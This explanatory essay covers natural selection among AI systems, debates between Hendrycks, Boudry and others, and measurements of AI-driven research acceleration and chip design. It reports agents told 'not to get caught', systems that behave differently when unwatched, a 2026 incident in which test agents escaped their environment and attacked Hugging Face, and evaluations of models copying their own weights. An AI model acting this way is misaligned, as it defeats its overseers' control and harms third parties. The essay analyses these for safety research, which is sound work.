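Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or accidental differences. An engineer could plan every machine in a population, and selection would still act on the population if some designs made more copies of themselves than others.

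Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which makes it possible to separate the effects of selection from those of redesign. For any trait that can be measured,

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the amount of the trait a machine has, *w* is the number of copies it makes, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a machine and its copies, and E is the average over all machines. Cov is the covariance, which is negative if machines with more of the trait tend to make fewer copies. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures any change between a machine and its copies, deliberate or not.

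Suppose 100 machines spend 10 per cent of their effort on music and another 100 spend none. Each musical machine makes 9 copies before it wears out, and each of the others makes 10. The average effort spent on music falls from 5 per cent among the original machines to about 4.74 per cent among their 1,900 copies. The covariance between effort on music and number of copies is −2.5, and the average number of copies is 9.5, so the equation gives the same fall of 0.26 percentage points. After 44 rounds, fewer than 1 per cent of the machines make music. The musical machines die out altogether only if something they need is scarce, since each still makes 9 copies.

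Suppose that in the first round every machine deliberately builds copies that spend one percentage point more on music than it does. The redesign adds 1 percentage point to the average and selection subtracts 0.26, so the average rises by 0.74. Design can therefore outweigh selection, but only if most machines cooperate. If a few refuse, they make more copies than the rest, and their descendants gradually outnumber the others.

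The biologist Thomas Ray saw designed programs evolve in Tierra, a digital world he created around 1990. He wrote a self-copying program 80 instructions long and let errors occur in the copies. Programs of 45 instructions that he hadn't designed soon appeared. They couldn't copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions instead. Others then evolved to exploit these parasites. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* also lists deception and arms races among the results. Tierra's programs couldn't plan, however, so we can't learn much from the experiment about machines that can see what selection is doing to them.

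### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers beings that can plan. He imagines that human minds can run as software and copy themselves quickly, so the time children take to grow up no longer limits the pace of evolution.

In one of his scenarios, these minds replace some of their own parts with standard modules from specialist suppliers. If buying a module is always more efficient than keeping one's own, minds may outsource more and more until none of them is conscious. The economy could then go on inventing and building things that no conscious being would enjoy.

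In the other scenario, work replaces all other activity. Art, humour and play may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, for instance by showing potential mates how healthy or clever they were. If software minds had more efficient ways to prove their abilities, time spent on jokes would be wasted. Minds that only worked would then multiply faster than minds that also had fun.

Bostrom presents these as possibilities, not forecasts. They are a serious difficulty for Tegmark because every mind in them could have full control over its own design, including its body and behaviour, and still not be the master of its destiny. A mind could foresee where the population was heading and dislike it, but could only work harder or fall behind.

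### Hendrycks on competition between AI systems

Hendrycks thinks selection will affect AI well before machines run their own factories. Companies already keep the systems that work, copy what their competitors do well and drop the rest. He compares this to web browsers, where Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. Browsers didn't have to reproduce for selection to act on them, because companies based later versions on successful earlier ones.

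He argues that competition may leave natural selection as a dominant force in AI development, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an AI system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions, even though lions don't intend to spread their genes.

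Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few more profitable things, so it tends to earn more and other companies copy it. As people come to trust the agents, they check them less and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A responsible company can't solve the problem alone, because less scrupulous rivals would overtake it. If AI systems eventually developed their own successors, Hendrycks thinks billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime.

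The story holds only if breaking the law is profitable. Customers, courts and insurers can make it expensive, and a company that can't trust its own agent with money has a good reason to replace it. Hendrycks accepts that institutions could change what succeeds, and he suggests regulation and constraints on what agents can do. The dispute is mostly about how well these would work if an agent were better at hiding its actions than its supervisors were at detecting them.

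### The comparison with domestic animals

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this makes it likely to become selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, since they vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But for thousands of years people have decided which dogs breed, and in many breeds they have chosen gentle and obedient ones, so a dog that attacks people may leave no puppies.

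They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two different senses. His three conditions apply to any selection, including selective breeding, but his examples of selfishness come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They argue that current AI is domesticated because humans decide which systems to develop, copy and withdraw. OpenAI, for example, developed GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4.

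AI development also differs from evolution in that engineers can make large changes at once and companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith in which a process can be more or less Darwinian, and they place AI development far from the clearest Darwinian cases. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI to kill.

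This is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish machines, but it is less reassuring about deception. Boudry and Friederich reply that a machine would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. But the process can start without a hidden motive. If people can judge only how a system behaves while they watch, their choices will favour systems that look obedient, including any that behave differently when nobody is checking. Hendrycks similarly says that merely appearing useful can help a product spread.

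Boudry and Friederich also consider AI that improves itself. If such a system chose its successors by explicit criteria, its evolution would be no more blind than selective breeding. This supports Tegmark in the case of a single system, but it isn't enough when there are many, because each could plan its own successors without anyone planning the population. People plan families with contraception, but those who want more children still tend to leave more descendants. If that wish is partly heritable, it will spread. Boudry and Friederich recognise a version of this problem in markets, which can produce results that no company intended.

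### Breeders, ecosystems and escaped machines

The comparison with dogs led to a further exchange in 2026. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to *Evolvable AI*, The Living Library's summary of their paper, they think current trends may soon produce AI that can evolve.

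They object that breeders select farm animals for things like milk and meat, which hardly affect whether a farmer can control them. People select AI for intelligence, which could close the gap that makes human control possible. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades without making them harder to control. The example is rather weak because a chess computer can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent may be able to run programs, send messages and copy files.

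Müller and his colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and change a model whose weights are public. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, even if many people do it. Medieval farmers bred different crops and dogs without a central plan, and if breeders have different aims, all AI is less likely to evolve in the same direction. That may be true of the average system, but a single variety that copied itself well could spread even if all the others were harmless.

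Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that present AI doesn't want anything. He says a language model does nothing when nobody is using it, and that its apparent deception is an imitation of deceptive people in its training text. One of his readers brought up an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They had not become a wild population, since no line of copies was surviving on its own and competing with others. But they did serious harm without any history of blind selection, so a lack of evolved drives doesn't offer much protection.

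Boudry accepts that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, meaning that it copied itself without human supervision, and he supports a ban on releasing such systems. He also accepts that attempts to destroy them could backfire, because an imperfect clean-up would leave behind the programs best at hiding, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

He still doubts that feral AI would end the world. Computer viruses are the closest comparison, and defenders have kept up with them for decades. He adds that parasites rarely kill off their hosts. This is less comforting when the parasite is new to the host. A fungus that people helped spread around the world has probably wiped out dozens of amphibian species. Most computer viruses also don't evolve by themselves, because their copies don't vary in useful ways. Their record may therefore be a poor guide to programs that could improve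 their own code.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle has often led people to ignore the downsides of going without a technology, as with nuclear power. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a ban on self-copying programs, since both sides want one. It would be harder to say when a system fell under the ban. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable signs that an AI deployment has become able to evolve.

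### When a single agent could stop selection

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a machine or a democratic world government. Hendrycks similarly allows that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection.

A singleton could stop selection without making all the machines alike. In the Price equation, selection on a trait stops when the covariance is zero, which happens if the machines don't differ in that trait or if the differences don't affect how many copies they make. A singleton could therefore tax the machines that make no music and subsidise the musical ones until both kinds made 9.5 copies. Bostrom has this sort of intervention in mind when he proposes changing what counts as fitness.

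To be free of evolution, a self-redesigning machine would have to meet three conditions. It must have no rivals outside its control, because a rival that devoted no resources to music or taxes could outgrow it. It must be able to prevent unauthorised copying, or find the copies before they become too numerous to remove. And its goals must survive its redesigns, or its parts could gradually begin to compete with one another.

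Exact copying would help with the last of these, because it would make accidental mutations extremely rare. But a machine that never changed would no longer be redesigning itself. To keep changing without creating competitors, it would have to approve each change centrally or make it everywhere at once. That would be harder across a galaxy than in one building, because a message to the nearest star beyond the Sun takes more than four years, and a colony there would have to make many decisions before it could get an answer.

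Humans could also do the coordinating. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his colleagues want AI systems' reproduction to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Under such control, a machine might redesign its chips and software and be safe from blind selection, but people would decide whether it had successors. It would meet Tegmark's definition of Life 3.0 but would not be the master of its own destiny.

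A machine could be both free of selection and in charge of its future only if it, or a group it belonged to, could keep every competitor in check. Even then, it would start with goals given to it by its makers and its training, and it would have to use those goals to decide whether to change them.

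## How far present AI redesigns its own software and hardware

Today's AI is far from controlling its own design, but it already does a large share of the work of building AI. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Some use the term more narrowly. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses it only for a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, and says that nobody has built one yet.

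Self-redesign involves several abilities, and an AI system could have some without the others. It might improve the code and methods that people use to train models, design a successor model, or design the chips it runs on. It might also make those chips and generate the electricity to run them, or copy itself without help. Tegmark doesn't require Life 3.0 to make its own chips, but a machine that can't make them still depends on people. Copying matters because his definition of life requires replication.

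### Improving code and training methods

Language models change the programs that engineers use to train and run models, but they don't usually change their own weights, so the next model gets much of the benefit. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code regardless of their value.

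Some of the work is not routine. In one case, when an upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the one causing the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally have taken two or three days.

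Anthropic also gives each new model the same small test. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs will become 52 times cheaper. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows very rapid progress at a task in which a program can time every attempt and keep the best one.

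Gains in systems that companies use have been smaller. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. The system sped up one of the matrix-multiplication routines in Gemini's training by 23 per cent. Gemini thus helped to speed up its own training, but the total training time fell by only 1 per cent because the routine took up only about a twentieth of it.

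Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a partial improvement like this one helps. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the speed of the whole job is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI made 80 per cent of research work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go about 3.6 times faster. It could never go more than 5 times faster, however much the AI improved at its share. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, because Claude now writes so much code that the people who review it have become a bottleneck. Claude reviews code too, but Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

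### Designing the next model

Designing a successor requires deciding which ideas are worth trying. This judgment is harder to test than coding, because nobody can time it and it may take months to find out whether a decision was right.

In the most ambitious experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model got 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model 80 per cent, closing 23 per cent of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6 per cent under the weak one's supervision, and closing 97 per cent would bring it to 79.4. In the experiment, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a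 week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Agents that can try many things in parallel are well suited to a problem with a reliable score, but most decisions about a new model have no such score.

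Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had chosen a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose next step was better. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the 64 and 20 per cent rates held generally, researchers would have to choose badly in at least about two-thirds of their decisions for Claude's suggestions to be better more than half the time.

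In September 2026 the company introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out, which it explains in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. At AL0 no AI takes part, and at AL5 AI does everything, from spotting a problem to putting the solution to use. One level below that, at AL4, AI "leads", which means that it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None was at AL5. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives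 1 per cent for March, so nearly all of the rise took five months.)

It is hard to know how much to trust the 26 per cent figure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July work records, messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude decided which level each belonged to, so Anthropic's own product was grading its own importance. Even a neutral judge would have to decide how to weigh a short conversation about what to train next against a week of debugging.

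OpenAI reports similar figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announces an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning was only a tiny share of the text the agents produced. That share may understate their influence, since a good idea about what to study can fit into one sentence, but OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

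*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an outside test that gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this would happen, but they fit the companies' own accounts, in which agents are much better at carrying out research than at directing it.

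People also decide which successors to train. On 7 August, after early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required it to run in more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips that researchers assigned to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers gave more chips to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so the company could hold back one model without greatly reducing the total amount of training.

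### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Code counts and success rates don't measure how fast the models themselves are improving. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, cites the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

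About six weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. They think Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

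The two documents conflict less than they seem to. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, the pace without AI's share of the increase would have been 1.2, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). On METR's central figures, AI's own contribution is therefore still less than a doubling, though the range is wide enough for the true contribution to be well above or below that.

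METR also gives reasons to be careful with the index. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve fastest at these. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster. The result also depends on newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. By including them, METR got a higher figure than the 1.7 times given in the system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5.

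Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR has shown some independence by criticising the company before. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it overlooked that AI could speed research up a lot before automating it completely. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thinks the company's public August report understated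 the acceleration.

Staff surveys err in the other direction. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, informal polls put the figure at about 12 times for the best internal model. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If everyone worked 12 times as fast but the company moved only twice as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that nearly half of what determines its pace hadn't sped up. Part of that may be time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

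Those involved seem to agree that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping people. Staff told METR that research advances mostly through such assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

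Forecasts of when AI will develop its own successors differ widely. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. The blogger thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, records disagreement about how likely a dramatic acceleration is.

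Extrapolating the rise from 1 to 26 per cent seems especially risky. It would show when Claude might lead nearly all the work under a person's supervision, not when it might do the work alone. Anthropic argues, however, that AI could greatly speed up progress without ever acquiring good judgement about research. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design that today's language models use, come years apart, and most of the work in between is making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic is probably right, but people would then still be choosing the direction of research.

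### Designing chips

AI has made less difference to hardware than to software. Software was already helping people to design chips long before language models existed. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers use a specialised programming language to describe what a circuit should do. Software converts the description into logic gates and helps to place and connect them, and engineers run simulations to look for errors.

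AlphaEvolve proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's TPUs, the chips on which the company trains and runs its AI models. The change removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still gave the right answers and included it in a forthcoming chip. An AI system therefore altered the kind of hardware it runs on, but the change was very small, and Novikov and colleagues mention that the standard design software had found the same saving independently.

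Google's other well-known example, chip layout, has caused a long dispute. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used AI to decide where the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory, should go. The program places blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on the length and crowding of the wires. After many rounds of practice, it could lay out a new chip in under six hours, and the team said the results matched or beat those of human experts. Google later named the system AlphaChip and said it had placed 25 blocks on a TPU in 2024, up from 10 on an earlier one.

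Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the method as well as they could and compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random moves and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Simulated annealing generally did better, and so did a commercial program. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had skipped the training on earlier chips, which was the main point of the method, and had used much less computing power.

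The reply is fair, since a system that learns from experience should do worse without it. But the original work relied on Google's private chip designs, so outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating it exactly. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests its engineers find it helpful, but it doesn't show that the older methods would have done worse with the same time and computing power. Who is right may not matter much for the question of self-redesign, because AlphaChip only arranges parts that people have already chosen.

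Other systems have designed whole processors, though simple ones. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reported that a program had designed a complete processor in under five hours from examples of its inputs and the correct outputs. A factory made the chip, which could run the Linux operating system and was about as fast as an Intel 486 from the early 1990s. In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported in *Design Conductor* that its AI agents had turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a small processor in 12 hours. The layout was for an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory can make that exact version.

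These results are closer to self-design than AlphaChip is, because people specified what the processor should do and machines produced the design. But these processors are still far simpler than the chips that train language models, which have tens of billions of transistors, fast memory beside them and links to thousands of other chips. A mistake missed before manufacture can delay such a chip by months and cost many millions of dollars.

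### Factories and electricity

Making a chip is much harder to automate than designing one, and AI systems do none of it without people. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the patterns on the most advanced chips, and the machines' parts come from thousands of suppliers. A slice of silicon goes through more than a thousand steps and spends about three months in the factory. Automated vehicles already carry it between machines, and software checks it for defects. But people build the factory, install and repair the machines, and obtain the very pure materials that chipmaking requires.

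New chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020, and the plant didn't begin large-scale production until late 2024. A data centre may also have to wait years for new power lines and large transformers. Anthropic names both chip manufacturing and the growth of the electricity grid among the things that could limit AI progress. An AI system might help by planning a factory or finding a cheaper way to cool a data centre, even if it couldn't replace a worn-out part itself.

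### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could contribute to its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce more capable AI on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which let future AI do more computation. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips, so more AI systems can run and help with the next round of building.

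An improved training method can reach thousands of chips as soon as someone installs the new program. A better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them in data centres, and the factory may need new equipment first. Producing more chips of any design may require more factories, mines and power stations. The chip design and chip production loops are therefore slower than the software loop, but they could continue after software improvements for a fixed number of chips had run out.

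Whether any loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. In the software loop, suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed number of chips. Let *R* be the total amount of research so far, and *A* the amount the latest AI can do in a day. If each doubling of *R* multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*r*</sup>, the time needed to double *R* is multiplied by 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> with each doubling.

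If *r* is 1.2 and one doubling takes 100 days, the next takes 87 days and the one after that takes 76. Progress keeps speeding up until something else limits it. If *r* is 0.8, the following doublings take 115 and then 132 days, so AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes 100 days. Small differences in *r* have large effects, and nobody knows its value well. The calculation leaves out the time experiments take. If researchers need to test ideas on large numbers of chips, a cleverer AI may spend much of its time waiting for results.

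METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled doesn't show which of these cases we are in. Good coding agents could double the pace just once, as a company gets one large benefit from giving everyone a computer. An accelerating loop would produce a series of further increases, each caused by the one before. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent faster progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in its final view.

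### Copying itself

To copy itself without its makers' help, a model would have to get its weights onto another computer and keep them running there. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, leading models could do many of the separate tasks involved but still struggled with some of the hardest.

Computers have become much better at such tasks since then, so older results are a poor guide to the latest models. A successful copy would still need chips and electricity that belong to someone, and large models need a lot of both. Copying is also different from improving, and a fairly simple program could spread without being able to improve itself.

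### Redesigning human bodies

Humans might also reach Life 3.0 by redesigning themselves. Implants are the most familiar method, but they leave nearly all of the body and brain unchanged.

Doctors can now design a genetic treatment for one patient. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose liver couldn't clear ammonia from his blood because of a fault in one gene. In about six months, they developed a treatment that corrected a single letter of DNA in some of his liver cells. His future children wouldn't inherit the correction. Human self-redesign is still modest compared with AI training. A training run sets billions of weights in a new model, and its makers can start again if the result is bad.

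Scientists have made much larger changes to microbes. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterial genome of about 1.1 million letters, nearly all copied from an existing bacterium, and put it into a living cell, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. In 2016 the institute made a smaller version with 473 genes and still didn't know what 149 of them did. The human genome is almost 3,000 times as long as the one from 2010. A redesigned person would also be much harder to test, because it would take decades to see how an embryo turned out as an adult, whereas an AI company can evaluate a new model within months. There are also good ethical reasons for caution, since the embryo can't consent.

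### Scores on the five abilities

The table gives rough judgements of how well an unaided person, a human laboratory that uses AI, and a leading AI model working alone can do each of the five things. The person's column rates the ability to change oneself, so skills correspond to code, a child to a successor model, and the body to chips. The other two columns rate the ability to change the AI.

The laboratory scores high on everything except making its own chips and power, most of which it buys. An unaided person scores highest in that category, because a living body grows and repairs itself without any design. The model's ratings are low because people still supply the goals, the tests or the machines. They would be higher if they measured how much of the work the model does.

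| Ability | Unaided human | Human laboratory using AI | Frontier model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving code and training methods | Medium: can choose what to learn and how to practise | High: AI writes most of the code, while people set goals and review it | Medium: can improve code against a clear test, but people supply the test |
| Designing a successor | Low: can teach a child but not choose its brain | High: people choose the direction and AI does much of the rest | Low: no measured part of Anthropic's research runs without people |
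| Designing chips | Low: can build muscle, within inherited limits | High: engineers combine AI with older design software | Low: can lay out a simple processor from a human specification |
| Making chips and power | High: the body builds and repairs itself, given food | Low: relies on specialist factories and usually on the public grid | None: depends on people for both |
| Copying itself | Low: can have children but not copy what it has learned | High: can copy a trained model exactly | Low: can do parts of the process in tests, and would need someone else's computers |

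## Whether AI is a major evolutionary transition

Tegmark defines his stages by what a living thing can redesign, but some of the largest changes in the history of life involved no design. Two microbes merged to form a new kind of cell, and single-celled organisms evolved into animals. Evolutionary biologists call such changes major transitions, and some think AI, or a partnership between AI and people, could be the next one. By their criteria, the machines' capabilities matter less than what reproduces and how information passes between generations.

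### Two marks of a major transition

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of major evolutionary transitions in a book and a paper in 1995. Their eight transitions include the origins of chromosomes, sexual reproduction, animals and human language. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, explain that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined a transition mainly as a change in how "information is stored and transmitted". Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also noticed that things that could replicate independently before a transition could often replicate only as parts of something larger after it.

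Animal and plant cells are an example of this loss of independence. Their ancestors were an archaeon and a bacterium, each of which could live and divide by itself. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Mitochondria still divide, but they can't live outside the cell, and they are passed to the next generation only when the cell reproduces.

Language has only one of the two marks. It gave people a new way to pass on information, but they still reproduce as individuals. Critics objected that a list containing both language and the merger of two microbes did not describe a single kind of event, so many biologists now count only transitions in individuality, in which formerly separate units come to reproduce and be selected as one. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* notes that this approach leaves out both sex and language.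 Szathmáry also gave individuality more weight when he revised the theory in 2015, but the last of his seven transitions is still the origin of human societies with language, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*. Whether AI qualifies may therefore depend on which version of the theory we use.

None of the versions ranks events by importance. Mills and colleagues point out that the photosynthesis that put oxygen in the air isn't a major transition, although animals could hardly have evolved without it. Naked mole-rat colonies do count as one. AI could therefore fail the test and still change the world far more than some events that pass it. The list also isn't a series of stages that all life goes through, since bacteria have gone on living alongside every new kind of individual.

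### Counting the world's information

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, argue that digital technology has the features of a new system for storing and passing on information. Cells copying DNA make between one error in a hundred million letters and one in ten billion, while digital copying can reach about one in 10<sup>17</sup>. Some files also spread much more widely than others, which resembles natural selection, although people make most of the changes on purpose. They think digital and biological information might compete, or might combine in a superorganism that divides the work between them.

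They also compare quantities. By their estimate, the world's digital storage held about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes in 2014. All the cells on Earth contain about 5.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> pairs of DNA letters, and a byte can record four pairs, so the DNA comes to about 1.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> bytes. If storage grows by a fraction *g* each year, the time it takes to catch up is

years = ln(1.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> / 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>) / ln(1 + *g*)

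The team says that storage, growing at 30 to 38 per cent a year, would catch up in about 110 years. That is right for 38 per cent, but at 30 per cent it would take about 135 years. They also say that storage has been doubling every two and a half years, and at that rate it would take about 128 years.

A more serious problem is that the DNA figure counts the same information repeatedly. A person has roughly 3 trillion cells that contain DNA, and each holds about 1.5 gigabytes, counting the genes from both parents. By this method, one human body contains nearly as much information as all the world's computers did in 2014, although almost all of that information is one genome repeated 3 trillion times.

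If we count each species once, the result is completely different. Some estimates put the number of microbial species as high as a trillion. If each had a genome of 5 million letters, the total would be a little over 10<sup>18</sup> bytes, or about one four-thousandth of what computers held in 2014. Digital storage overtook DNA long ago on this count, and on the other it won't do so for a century. (Digital files are full of copies too, so a fair comparison would have to remove those as well.)

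Extending any growth rate for a century is also risky. Gillings and colleagues acknowledge that continued growth would need more energy or a major technical advance. Materials could be a problem too. Even if each bit needed only one atom of silicon, far less than any present device uses, the storage would weigh about 5 billion tonnes, more than all the cement the world makes in a year.

Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, estimated how fast living things and machines send information, rather than how much they store. Their rough figure for living things is 10<sup>24</sup> bits a second, about a billion times the figure for technology. They calculate that technology could overtake life in about 90 years if its growth stays exponential, an assumption they treat as doubtful. Closing that gap in 90 years requires growth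 of about 26 per cent a year.

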